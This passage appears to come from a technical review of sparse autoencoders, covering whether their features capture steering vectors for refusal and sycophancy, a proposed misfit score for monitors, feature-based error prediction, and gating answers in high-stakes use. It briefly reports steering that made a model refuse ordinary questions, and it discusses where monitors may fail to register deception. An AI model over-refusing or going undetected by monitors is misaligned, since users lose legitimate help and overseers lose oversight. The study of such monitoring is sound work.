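Attempts to reconstruct particular vectors suggest that the errors often come from the encoder rather than the dictionary. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied task vectors in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small" shows the model a task by example. The task vector is the average activation at the arrows, and it can make the model perform the task without examples. When the researchers passed these vectors through an SAE, the reconstructions used more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and had noticeably less effect than the originals.

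They then kept the dictionary fixed and tuned the feature strengths, starting from the SAE's own values. They steered the model with the decoded vector, measured the model's loss on the task, and adjusted the strengths to lower that loss while penalising the number of features. The tuned vectors used 50% to 80% fewer features and kept the effect, so the dictionary evidently already contained directions that could produce the behaviour.

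Tuning can also hide a gap in the dictionary. A dictionary has many more features than an activation has dimensions, so with enough features it can usually reproduce almost any vector. Success is therefore informative only if a few features suffice. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tuned the feature strengths for their effect on the task, so the resulting features may produce the behaviour through a different mechanism from the original vector.

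In one research team's experiments, small sets of features worked better for refusal than for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team rebuilt a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, from two features, and removing the rebuilt direction stopped refusals at least as well as removing the original. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages gave the same two features. Using more or fewer features gave worse results, though, and the team warned that the finding might not be robust. A three-feature version of a sycophancy vector was less effective than the original, and on Gemma models the team found no small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering. This could be the gap that $U$ is meant to reveal, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such set exists.

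More recent work also finds that refusal involves more than one feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates features shared between categories of refusal from those specific to one category. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal direction corresponds to features for hedging, politeness, apologies and the standard opening of a refusal. Only the last of these produces the opening token responsible for the causal effect.

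The dictionary in that study had no feature that marked confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer. Either the SAE missed such a feature or the model doesn't represent the difference between confabulating and answering correctly. A steering vector that reliably induced confabulation and had a high $U$ would favour the first explanation.

How well features seem to work also depends on how researchers choose them. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to follow formatting rules without stating them. For lowercase text, a mean-difference vector succeeded 95.56% of the time and the best single feature 92.22%. For JSON, a data format, the figures were 97.56% and 43.9%. Xie steered with only one feature at a time, so the JSON gap might mean that the dictionary is missing something or that the behaviour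 needs several features at once.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a more pessimistic result. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, the feature matching the concept was among the top 20 in the steering vector's decomposition at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The test is narrow, because a dictionary could reproduce a vector's effect through features with other labels. Feeding the vector straight to the encoder would also give a poor decomposition, because of the encoder's bias.

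By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAE features could steer Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. They chose features by comparing each feature's activity with the tags users had given forum posts, and set each feature's steering strength separately. The choice of features and strengths had therefore contributed to earlier poor results on the same benchmark.

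Another option is to train a new SAE on steering vectors, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does. The SAE's decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed vector is a sum of learned directions. This can help explain the vectors, but it doesn't test whether the existing features used for monitoring register the behaviour.

### How the size of the push affects the score

Even when the SAE has the right feature, a small push may fail to activate it. Suppose we add a JumpReLU feature along the third axis, with a threshold of 1.5, to the SAE in the three-number example. On $(3, 4, 1)$ the feature's raw score is 1, so it is off. The table shows what happens when we push along that axis.

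| Push | Output change | Change from features alone | Score with the feature | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With a push of 0.4, the raw score is 1.4, which is below the threshold. With a push of 2, the raw score is 3, and the feature jumps from 0 to 3, overshooting by 1. The overshoot stays at 1 as the push grows, so its share of the change shrinks. A missing feature gives a score of 1 at every strength. The smallest push is therefore not always the safest choice, although it would be for a first-order prediction. TopK SAEs have a related problem. A feature that the push activates displaces another, so the decoded change also includes the loss of the displaced feature.

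Strong steering can also create activations that the model never produces on its own. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce. Prompts can produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof also covers vectors made from average differences in activations. Even if someone chose a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

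Mishra and colleagues also tested three small models with a search that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. However, an exact match is a very strict standard. Even a push of a millionth would fail it, though it would barely change the SAE's output. The proof therefore doesn't show how strong steering must be to cause false alarms.

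In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical way to recognise unnatural activations. They drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and passed both through a layer. The real activations usually grew somewhat longer, while the random vectors tended to shrink. At the best layer, this change in length separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. In later layers, the random vectors gradually behaved more like real activations, which suggests that the model corrects unusual activations as it runs.

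They also found that activations lie in basins, regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations into. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations for refusals and for compliant answers lay in different basins, and moving one token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. As with the plateaus in GPT-2, a small push to an activation may therefore have little effect, while a slightly larger one changes the answer.

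Such a boundary could distort $U$. Suppose the output is whether the model refuses, and it refuses when its activation along some direction passes 10. The activation is currently 6, and the features always capture 70% of the push. A push of 5 raises the activation to 11 and causes a refusal, but the features alone raise it only to 9.5, which doesn't, so the score is 1. With a push of 8, the features alone raise it to 11.6. Both versions then refuse and the score is 0, even though the features capture the same share of the push. Using logits as the output would soften the jump but might not remove it.

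Steering in a straight line can be a poor choice for concepts that lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths that follow a curve fitted to the model's activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's natural outputs. On a straight path, a high score might only mean that the SAE had never been trained on the region between the activations for two days.

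*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the general risk of steering by assuming that activations become less valid, and the model less capable, the further steering moves them from natural activations. This assumption fits the degenerate text that strong steering often produces. For example, Xie found that constant steering could make a model repeat a single word.

### Controls

A tester would need to measure the score at several steering strengths, starting with the weakest that clearly changes the output. The tester should stop when the steered activation's error norm, or its growth through the next layer, leaves the range for ordinary text. Rescaling each steered activation to its original length, as Xie does, removes one way that steering makes activations unnatural. A score that stays high at every strength tested is better evidence of a missing feature than a single high score.

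The tester should also compare the behaviour vector with random vectors of the same size. Differences between unrelated activations, which Lee and Heimersheim used, would work better here than vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. Those often affect the output so little that dividing by their effect would make the score unstable. If a refusal vector scores 0.7 and the activation differences also average 0.7, the SAE does not represent refusal especially badly.

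Two checks with known answers would show whether the score works. Steering along the direction of a feature that is already active should give a score near 0. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the thresholds or the encoder. Deleting the dictionary features that represent a behaviour should raise the score for that behaviour but leave the scores for other behaviours roughly unchanged. Refusal allows a version of the second check that requires no deletion, since SAEs trained on web text should score higher on refusal than SAEs trained on chats.

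The test needs several behaviours, because we can't draw conclusions about sycophancy from a low score for refusal, and it needs more than one vector for each. Cheng and colleagues made refusal vectors by three methods and found that they worked through largely the same circuits, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect. An SAE might therefore miss most of a steering vector and still capture the behaviour, so $U$ compares outputs instead of vectors.

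A steering vector may also contain more than the intended behaviour. All the corrigibility questions concerned changes to a language model, so Mayne and colleagues warn that their vector could include features for computing. A high score might then come from the subject of the questions rather than from corrigibility. As with a linear probe, the tester can only check behaviours chosen in advance.

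### An experiment for individual outputs

No published study appears to have tested this signal as an uncertainty estimate for individual outputs. Researchers have used SAEs to measure how a steering vector changes feature activations, but they did so to predict the vector's effects, not to judge the SAE. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which studies image models, derives a guarantee for feature-based steering from the SAE's reconstruction error. It uses the quality of the features to judge the steering, which is almost the reverse of the proposal here.

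For a single output, a monitor would apply stored behaviour vectors to the model's activations on that output and compute $U$ for each. A high score for deception would mean that the features might not register deception in this context, not that the model was deceiving anyone. This would take considerable computation, because each score needs two extra runs of the later layers, one with the full push and one with the feature changes alone. Seven behaviours at three strengths would take 42 runs, and adding one random control for each score would double that.

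Testing the idea requires outputs for which researchers know whether the features failed. They could create such cases by removing some of the features linked to a behaviour from a chat-trained SAE. They would then collect held-out answers that show the behaviour, record which ones a monitor using the remaining features missed, and check whether $U$ is higher for those answers. To keep the test fair, they would have to build the vectors and set the monitor's threshold on other prompts.

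The comparison has to be among outputs that use the same dictionary. Otherwise the score could reach a high AUROC just by distinguishing damaged dictionaries from intact ones. The score should also beat the error norm and the KL divergence from a substitution test, which both take far less computation. If $U$ hardly varies between outputs, it could still be used to audit a dictionary once for each behaviour, but there would be no reason to compute it for every answer.

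## Whether poor feature fit predicts wrong answers

A misfit score would be more useful if it also predicted wrong answers. It may not, because features can fit well or poorly whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good fit** | Llama 3 8B correctly completes the conclusion about the violinist, and the reconstruction barely changes its output. | A model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, using accurate features for Australia and Sydney. |
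| **Poor fit** | Llama 3 8B correctly completes the conclusion about the enzyme, but the reconstruction changes its prediction. | A model misunderstands a question in Russian, and the SAE has few features for Russian. |

The right answers come from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's substitution tests, and the wrong ones are invented. A misfit score would flag the correct enzyme answer and miss the incorrect Sydney answer.

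Poor fit and mistakes could still tend to occur together, for example if both are more common on unfamiliar topics. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the features fit poorly on 200 of them. The model gets 40% of those 200 wrong, but only 15% of the other 800. Flagging every answer with poor fit would catch 80 of the 200 mistakes but also flag 120 correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.625. Fit alone is a weak detector of mistakes here, even though the error rate is nearly three times as high when the fit is poor.

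The obvious alternative is the model's own confidence, such as the probability it gives its answer, which takes almost no extra computation but can be high even when the answer is wrong. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The 4B model got 41.4% of questions wrong on average, and on 39.3% of all questions it gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.7. Flagging only answers below 0.7 would therefore miss about 95% of its mistakes. These probabilities are shares among the answer letters only, so they are higher than the model's raw probabilities. Confidence may still rank the answers usefully, but a score that picked out confident mistakes would be valuable even if it predicted errors less well overall.

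### Features for known and unknown entities

Much of the work on predicting mistakes from SAE features follows *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), who asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on far more known than unknown entities, or the reverse, for all four types.

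The best features seem to track whether the model recognises a name. One "unknown" feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the made-up film "20 Angry Men". Strengthening it made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities and even decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening a "known" feature made the model invent a birth date for a made-up player.

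These pushes were about twice as long as the activations, so they don't show what the features do at their normal strength. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence of what the feature normally does. The feature also seems to reduce later layers' attention to the name, and they need that attention to retrieve facts about it.

A model can recognise a name and still answer incorrectly, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate experiment on mistakes. They excluded refusals and searched for features whose activation strength just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. They do not report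 a comparable figure for the model's output confidence, so it is unclear whether the feature adds any information beyond that confidence.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the entity experiment on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% CI 0.731 to 0.898), compared with 0.887 (95% CI 0.823 to 0.941) for a linear probe. The intervals overlap considerably, so the difference is not statistically clear, though a larger test might well find one.

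Steering with that one feature did not affect whether the model refused the right questions. Removing 200 features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model confabulate more. The result had looked like a success until Vicentino had Claude check the answers, which showed that wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to zero. Even without the intervention, the model was usually wrong about supposedly known entities, so recognition was a poor guide to correctness in this test.

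### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

A feature that predicts mistakes may only reflect how unsure the model is. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from correctness using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to MMLU questions. They called an answer confident if the entropy over the four options was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest, and they left out the middle half.

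Patel and colleagues then compared each feature's activity on confident right answers with its activity on uncertain right answers and on confident wrong answers. A feature that is more active on uncertain right answers must relate to something other than correctness, presumably uncertainty. A feature that is more active on confident wrong answers relates to incorrectness. They call features that meet both conditions confounded. The table gives their results for Llama.

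| Feature type | Number found | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | A single feature lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Almost none |
| Confounded | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% |

The incorrectness features would be the most useful for monitoring, because they should mark confident mistakes. But classifiers trained on them did little better than guessing on new questions. When Patel and colleagues split the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of these features still counted as incorrectness features, and most of the others became confounded. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance.

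Suppressing the 55 confounded features cut average entropy by 75%, while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The model became far more confident but was wrong almost as often. Anyone who uses output confidence to catch mistakes would have to check that this method still works after such a change.

Among the features, the confounded ones predicted mistakes best. A classifier using three of them at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of output entropy. When Patel and colleagues withheld every answer that the classifier gave less than a 60% chance of being right, the model still answered 53% of questions, and accuracy on those rose to 81.3%. They compared this only with offering the model an "I don't know" option, which it rarely chose. Given its AUROC, output entropy would probably have done about as well. However, the features can be read at layer 18 of 32, before the model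 has finished computing its answer.

### Many weak signals

Which features a classifier uses may not matter much, because many of them carry a little information about correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that 307 of 24,576 features in GPT-2 small correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, which accounts for less than 6% of the variance.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 1,000 features each. The mean AUROC was 0.715 for separating wrong answers from right ones, and 0.739 for separating confident mistakes from clear-cut correct answers. The features therefore carry some information about the mistakes that a simple confidence threshold would miss. However, these answers varied in confidence, and without a comparison it is unclear whether confidence alone would have separated them as well.

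They also adapted the method of *HalluSAE* (2026), which picks 100 features according to how directly each favours a right or wrong answer. The adapted version reached an AUROC of 0.775, only slightly better than the 0.761 reached with 100 random active features.

Some predictive features seem to depend on the format of the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the prompt wording and the order of the options, then ranked features by how much each depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the option order, and properties of the text such as its length and topic. A feature failed if it was in the top 20% of any ranking. Of the features chosen by *HalluSAE*'s method, 95.5% failed in every setting where the method chose them. But this test is strict, since $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of all features would fail if the four rankings were unrelated.

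Changing single features rarely corrected a mistake. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected features that passed the format test and changed them on the words of the question or the options. In 41,280 such tests, 35 changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The selected features corrected only 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features.

### Comparison with output confidence

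*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) suggests that an unsure model activates features that compete with one another. Each question's score is the 5th percentile of the pairwise cosine similarities between the directions of up to 50 of the strongest active features. The score is low if some of these directions strongly oppose each other.

On 400 factual questions put to Gemma 2 2B, this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token. Harshavardhan chose half the questions because the model's answers varied widely across repeated samples, and half because the answers mostly agreed. Leaving out the questions in between probably made both AUROCs higher than they would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

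| Study | What the score separates | AUROC from features | AUROC of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | 0.732 | None reported |
| Vicentino | Known and unknown entities | 0.814 | 0.887 (linear probe) |
| Harshavardhan | Right and wrong answers | 0.689 | 0.808 (top-token probability) |
| Patel and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | 0.787 | 0.805 (output entropy) |
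| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, using *HalluSAE*'s method | Right and wrong answers | 0.775 | 0.761 (random features) |

The rows come from different models and questions, so only the two AUROCs within a row are comparable. Output confidence did better than the features in both studies that used it as a baseline.

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt inside a model without using an SAE. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, start from words that express doubt or certainty. They use the model's average derivatives to work out which directions in an earlier layer make these words more likely, then subtract the directions for certainty from those for doubt. This gives four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The uncertainty score for a written chain of reasoning $r$ is

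$$S(r) = A(r)\,\overline{H}(r)$$

where $A$ measures how far the activation at the end of the reasoning leans towards any of the four kinds of doubt, and $\overline{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The method needs no examples of right and wrong answers.

Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score had an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy alone. Counting the tokens in the response gave 0.686, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When Braun, Loose and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to 0.524, close to guessing, while that of their score fell only to about 0.69. At similar lengths, $A$ alone averaged about 0.67 and entropy alone about 0.66, so each signal provided some information that the other lacked.

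A misfit score could be useful in the same way, by adding information to a confidence score even if it was a weaker predictor on its own. A test of this would also need to control for answer length, since longer answers usually activate more distinct features.

### Transfer to other kinds of text

A classifier for mistakes needs labelled examples, and it is much less useful if it works only on similar text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that detect answerability also work on other kinds of text. A question is answerable if the model has the information it needs to answer it. They selected features in Gemma 2 using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate.

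Results on other datasets varied widely. A few features matched the probe on a similar set of passages. Some also worked well on questions about celebrities, which the model can answer only if it has learned about the person, while the probe did badly on them. The same features did badly on yes/no questions. The SAE contained good features for most of the datasets where transfer was poor, but selecting features on SQuAD didn't find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not elsewhere.

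In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a clearer negative result for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Classifiers that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but got worse on the new data, while a linear probe remained nearly perfect on both. The team had expected a classifier with only a few features to transfer better than the probe, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns. Further training of the SAEs on chats narrowed the gap between the classifiers and the probe but did not close it.

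*HalluSAE* claims the opposite for detecting hallucinations, that its 100 features still work better than statistics of the raw activations when the subject changes. Since random features did nearly as well in the tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, any such advantage may have little to do with which features were chosen.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no classification tasks. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of five standard methods improved performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE classifiers included, and compared the two picks on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers didn't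 improve average performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

Validation data is misleading if it contains wrong labels or differs from the text the classifier will be used on. For these cases, Kantamneni and colleagues directly compared an SAE classifier with logistic regression on the activations. The SAE classifier did worse on average when labels were wrong, and often transferred worse across eight tasks in which the researchers changed the language, wording or type of example.

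### Using features to find problems in data

Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, replied to the DeepMind report that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier transfer better. In Marks's view, such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the feature labels and decide which features a classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers responded that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because good features for harmful intent should have performed nearly as well as the probe.

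Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test similar to Marks's on three tasks where SAE classifiers had transferred badly. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but on the third the classifier seemed to need all eight. Labels can therefore help, though the gains were small and the test covered only three tasks.

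SAEs gave their best results in finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, and one of the best fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their classifiers, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. Comparing the SAE with the probe therefore understates how useful the SAE was.

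In a post about their paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe a feature that picked out ungrammatical sentences that a public dataset had labelled as grammatical. They could eventually find the same errors with ordinary probes, but finding them was considerably easier with the features. This suggests monitoring a model for mistakes by using confidence or a linear probe to flag answers, and using features to investigate why a group of answers was wrong.

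### Active features and missing ones

All these studies use active features, whereas a misfit score measures what the features leave out, so the two can give opposite results. Suppose the first axis in the three-number example represents "unknown entity", and the model makes up an answer when its activation is $(3, 4, 0)$. The feature's strength of 3 suggests a mistake, but the reconstruction is perfect, so the error norm is zero. The better a dictionary represents the model's uncertainty, the less that uncertainty contributes to the misfit score.

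The success or failure of correctness features therefore doesn't show whether misfit predicts mistakes. Patel and colleagues' suppression experiments don't either, because they leave the reconstruction error in the activation in every run. Smith and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Their probes for harmful intent generally did slightly worse on SAE reconstructions than on the raw activations, so the SAEs had lost some information about intent. Researchers could repeat this comparison with probes for correctness, and train another probe on the error vector. If that probe predicted mistakes, the part of the activation that the features miss would contain information about correctness. But this would not show that a *larger* error makes a mistake more likely.

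The nearest evidence comes from Suresh and colleagues, who added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5% of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. As they added more typos, accuracy fell further and the number of active features rose. However, the typos could have caused each change independently. The results are also averages over whole sets of questions, so they don't show whether the model fails more often on questions that activate more features when the number of typos is the same. The number of active features is also an unreliable guide to reconstruction error.

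Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the unusual feature activations. They trained Llama on question-answering passages that speech recognition software had transcribed with errors, to bring its feature activations closer to the average for clean text. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the faulty transcripts, and almost as much on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%. We would expect little change on clean passages if unusual features had been the main cause of the mistakes, so much of the gain probably had another cause.

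A brief search found no study that tests whether reconstruction error predicts which individual answers are wrong and compares it with output confidence as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues' classifier for detecting reasoning mistakes used the influence of error nodes, but only together with other statistics.

Such a study would be fairly simple to run. For each answer, researchers would record the error norm, the KL divergence from a substitution test, the model's confidence and the answer's length. They would train one classifier to predict mistakes from confidence and length, and a second that also uses the error norm and KL divergence. The difference in AUROC on new questions would show how much these two misfit scores add. Repeating the comparison on confident answers alone would be worthwhile, since a warning is most valuable there. A model like Gemma 3 4B would make plenty of mistakes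 even among its confident answers.

The researchers would also need to compare answers within the same subject and language. If a model is worse at Russian than at English and its SAE has few features for Russian, the error norm will predict mistakes on a mixture of the two languages, but it may do so only by detecting Russian, which a language detector could do with far less compute. They would need more answers than Vicentino used, because Vicentino's confidence intervals extended 0.06 to 0.08 on either side, which is far too wide to detect a gain of 0.02.

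Finally, the study should use more than one SAE for the same model. Training an SAE on more Russian text would lower the error norm on Russian questions without changing any of the model's answers. The relation between poor fit and wrong answers therefore depends partly on the SAE, and anyone who replaced the SAE would have to measure the relation again.

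## Using the scores to withhold or escalate answers in high-stakes settings

A score that predicts mistakes only moderately well can still reduce how many of them reach users. A hospital or bank could use it as a gate, a rule that releases some of a model's answers and holds back the rest. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives the standard formulation, known as selective classification. A model $f$ answers the input $x$, and a gating function $g$ determines whether the answer goes out. If a high score $s(x)$ means more risk and $t$ is the threshold, then

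$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (release)} & \text{if } s(x) \le t \\ 0 \text{ (hold back)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The operator can withhold the answer, so that the user gets none, or escalate it to a person who checks it first.

### From token scores to a decision

Most misfit scores apply to one token, so they have to be combined into a single score per answer before they can be used to decide whether to withhold or escalate it. For a substitution test, taking the maximum of the per-token KL divergences is safer than taking the mean, which can hide a large change at one decisive token.

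The maximum score rises with answer length. If 1% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold independently, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of a false alarm and a 100-token answer has a 63% chance. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the scores of whole answers, preferably with a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

To choose a threshold, the operator needs answers from the intended use that were not used to train the SAE or design the score. People mark each answer right or wrong. The operator then picks a threshold on one part of this data and measures its performance on another, because measuring on the same part would make the gate look better than it is.

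Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the gate withholds 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. It withholds 195 answers, 60 wrong and 135 right. Of the 805 it releases, 40 are wrong, so the error rate among released answers falls from 10% to 5.0%. Withholding 195 answers at random would have left it at 10%.

### Risk-coverage curves and the cost of review

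Coverage is the share of answers that the gate releases, here 80.5%, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers, here the 5.0% error rate. Changing the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it, the AURC, summarises performance across all thresholds. For this model, a random score has an AURC of 0.10 because the error rate stays at 10% at any coverage. A perfect score has an AURC of about 0.005 because no wrong answers are released until coverage exceeds 90%.

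An operator uses one point on the curve, and the best point depends on how harmful mistakes are. The table adds two more thresholds to the example. It expresses the harm from mistakes as an equivalent number of reviews, and its figures hold if reviewers correct every mistake they see.

| Threshold | Held back | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released | Total cost if a mistake costs 8 reviews | Total cost if a mistake costs 40 reviews |
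|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 800 | 4,000 |
| Lenient | 80 | 65 | 7.1% | 600 | 2,680 |
| Middle | 195 | 40 | 5.0% | 515 | 1,795 |
| Strict | 445 | 15 | 2.7% | 565 | 1,045 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If one mistake is as bad as having to do 8 extra reviews, the middle threshold works best. If it is as bad as 40, reviewing every answer is better than using any of the gates. A mediocre score is therefore most useful when mistakes are moderately harmful or there are too few reviewers to check every answer. In the highest-stakes uses, it may only help reviewers decide which answers to check first.

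### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and this one doesn't. If the gate would release $k(t)$ wrong answers out of $n$ labelled calibration answers, the method picks the most lenient threshold for which

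$$\frac{k(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new answer is wrong and the gate releases it. The probability that the gate releases a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers. Exchangeable means that every order of the $n + 1$ answers is equally likely, as it would be if they were all drawn at random from the same source.

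The middle threshold in the example gives $41/1{,}001$, or 4.1%. To guarantee 2%, the gate could release at most 19 wrong answers out of the 1,000.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it counts mistakes as a share of all answers, including those held back. A limit of 2% therefore allows a 4% error rate among released answers if the gate releases only half. The simple rule can't limit that error rate directly, because a stricter threshold sometimes removes mostly right answers and raises the rate. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more mistakes than the limit allows.

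### Claiming an error rate below 1%

A hospital may want to claim that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in $n$ independent released answers would be $0.99^n$. This is just above 5% for 298 answers and just below it for 299:

$$0.99^{298} = 0.0500, \qquad 0.99^{299} = 0.0495$$

The hospital therefore needs 299 released answers without a mistake to make the claim with 95% confidence. It needs 473 if it allows one mistake and 628 if it allows two. It has to fix the threshold, the sample size and the number of allowed mistakes in advance, because otherwise it could keep trying thresholds until one passed by chance.

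Good gates often fail this test. A gate with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 answers without a mistake, and at 0.1% the chance is 74%. The gate in the example, with an error rate of 5%, has almost no chance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificates can't replace the test because they limit average prediction loss, not the share of wrong answers.

The claim also depends on new questions resembling those in the sample. Suppose all 299 answers were in English and the true error rate is 0.5%. Then a tenth of the questions begin to arrive in Russian, and the gate releases answers to them at the same rate as for English questions, even though 20% of the released Russian answers are wrong. The overall error rate rises to $0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.45\%$, which makes the claim false.

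Misfit scores matter most here, because an SAE is most likely to lack features for text unlike its training data. A high error norm might lead the gate to hold back the Russian answers, but the English sample provides no evidence that it will. The hospital could test each language separately, but testing ten languages would require 2,990 released answers with no mistakes.

### Using similarity to the training data

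Another approach is to lower the model's confidence when an input is unlike the examples behind the threshold. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this for classifiers without using an SAE. The method compares a compressed version of the model's activations with those for labelled training examples, and calculates three quantities:

- Similarity, $q$, is the number of nearest training examples, counted outwards from the closest, that the model classified correctly and that have the label it now predicts. The count stops at the first example that fails.
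- Distance, $d$, is 1 for an input very close to a training example and 0 for one further away than any in the calibration data.
- Magnitude is the usual raw score, $z_i$, for each label $i$.

The probability of label $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{(2 + q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_c (2 + q)^{d z_c}}$$

Suppose two labels have raw scores of 2 and 0. A standard softmax, which uses only these scores, gives the first label a probability of 88%. With $q = 50$ and $d = 0.8$, Schmaltz's formula gives it 99.8%. If the closest training example doesn't match, $q$ is 0 and the probability falls to 75%. If the input is further away than anything in the calibration data, $d$ is 0 and the probability is 50%, whatever the raw scores.

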